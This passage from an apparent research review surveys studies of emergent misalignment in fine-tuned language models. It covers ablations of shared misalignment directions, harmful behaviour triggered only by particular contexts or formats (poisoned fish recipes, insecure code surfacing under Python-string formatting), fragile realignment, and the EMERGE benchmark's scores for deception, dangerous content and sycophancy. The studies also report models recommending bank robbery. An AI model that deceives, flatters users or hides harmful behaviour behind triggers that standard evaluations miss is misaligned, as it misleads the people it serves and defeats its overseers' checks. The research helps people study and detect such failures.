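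A single concept could still produce this pattern if prompts close to the training data activated it more strongly. An ablation experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that explanation. They identified the direction in a model's internal activity that best separated misaligned from ordinary behavior. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions found after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.04.

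The researchers then removed directions from the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both models relied on the same internal concept of harm, the second removal should also have reduced misalignment. Training on bad advice about different subjects therefore seems to produce one shared change, and training on insecure code a different one. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that all their misaligned models shared a toxic persona, including those trained on insecure code. The two studies used different models and methods of finding directions, and no experiment has yet settled the disagreement.

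Context can also determine whether harmful behavior appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

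They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The harmful answers were not limited to coding, so the model had learned something broad but used it mainly when the prompt resembled the insecure-code examples. The labels in the Alice and Bob experiment had a similar effect. Fragmentation did limit the misalignment here, but it also made the misalignment harder to detect with the standard questions.

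### Brittle results and different kinds of harm

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to realign it, and another round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

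Response length therefore explains much of the apparent cure, but not the original misalignment. The experiment still gives reason for caution about claims that a little good data permanently repairs a model, and about relying on internal signs of misalignment. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt change in the added weights. Rao and colleagues sometimes saw such a change, but it did not reliably coincide with a change in behavior. They tested only one model.

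They also found little change on a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. This result and the refusal to give a napalm recipe are evidence against "do harm" as a description of what the models learned, because a model that consistently followed that rule would also help users who openly asked for something dangerous.

The most detailed evidence on unevenness comes from a benchmark called EMERGE, which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It tests eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, using 3,202 questions and excluding those on the subject of the fine-tuning data. If r is the proportion of a model's answers that show a behavior, the benchmark measures the change as

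Δ = (r after fine-tuning − r before) / (1 − r before)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer now shows the behavior. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and these controls changed very little. The table gives average results for five of the eight models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Capability is the average change on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

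| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-14B** | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

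Ministral-3-14B got worse at almost everything, but it also lost capability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect incompetence. Gemma-4-31B lost no capability and became much more deceptive, but hardly changed in most other ways. The formula makes this increase look large because models already answered 46% to 70% of these questions deceptively before fine-tuning. From those starting rates, a Δ of 0.425 is an increase of 13 to 23 percentage points.

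Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset. It may resist emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical explanation. They trained small sets of added weights, and because of this model's unusual architecture, those weights left one of the main pathways untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. They also used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

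Scores on the eight questions that most earlier studies used track a model's overall change reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.84, but are less informative about which behaviors have changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that began this research, averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, even though the training increased discrimination by 0.18.

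These models therefore seem to learn several broad tendencies that depend on context and share some internal mechanisms, rather than one concept of harm that they apply everywhere. Separate procedures for separate subjects would be a worse description, because learning to give bad advice about cars would then have no effect on their advice about money. The four-cell table in the first section treats unity as all or nothing, but here it depends on how many situations share a change and how strongly.

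### How far a goal spreads and which goal it is

Researchers can partly predict this spread before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the original model's activity on each test question overlapped with its activity on the training prompts. Where the overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the model's activity on the two in more similar ways. At the last token of the prompt, overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this similarity in a middle layer and 26% in the final layer. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5% in either layer. The measurements cover only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, but they support one part of the hypothesis, that what a model learns in one situation affects another more when the two share more inside the model.

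The distance that Li and colleagues used and the overlap both depend only on the prompts, so neither measures whether the lesson is good or bad. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the correct and incorrect advice answered the same questions, so each test question would be equally far from both sets. Yet only the incorrect advice changed the model's conduct, leading it to recommend robbing a bank.

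A unity score has the same limitation. If training on advice about a power grid can teach a model to refuse blackmail, the same kind of sharing can lead a model trained on bad advice about cars to give bad advice about money. To predict which goal will spread, researchers also need to know what the training answers reward and which of the model's existing concepts would explain those answers, including concepts it learned from stories about villains. Making a model more unified without checking these things would also spread any mistake in its training data further.
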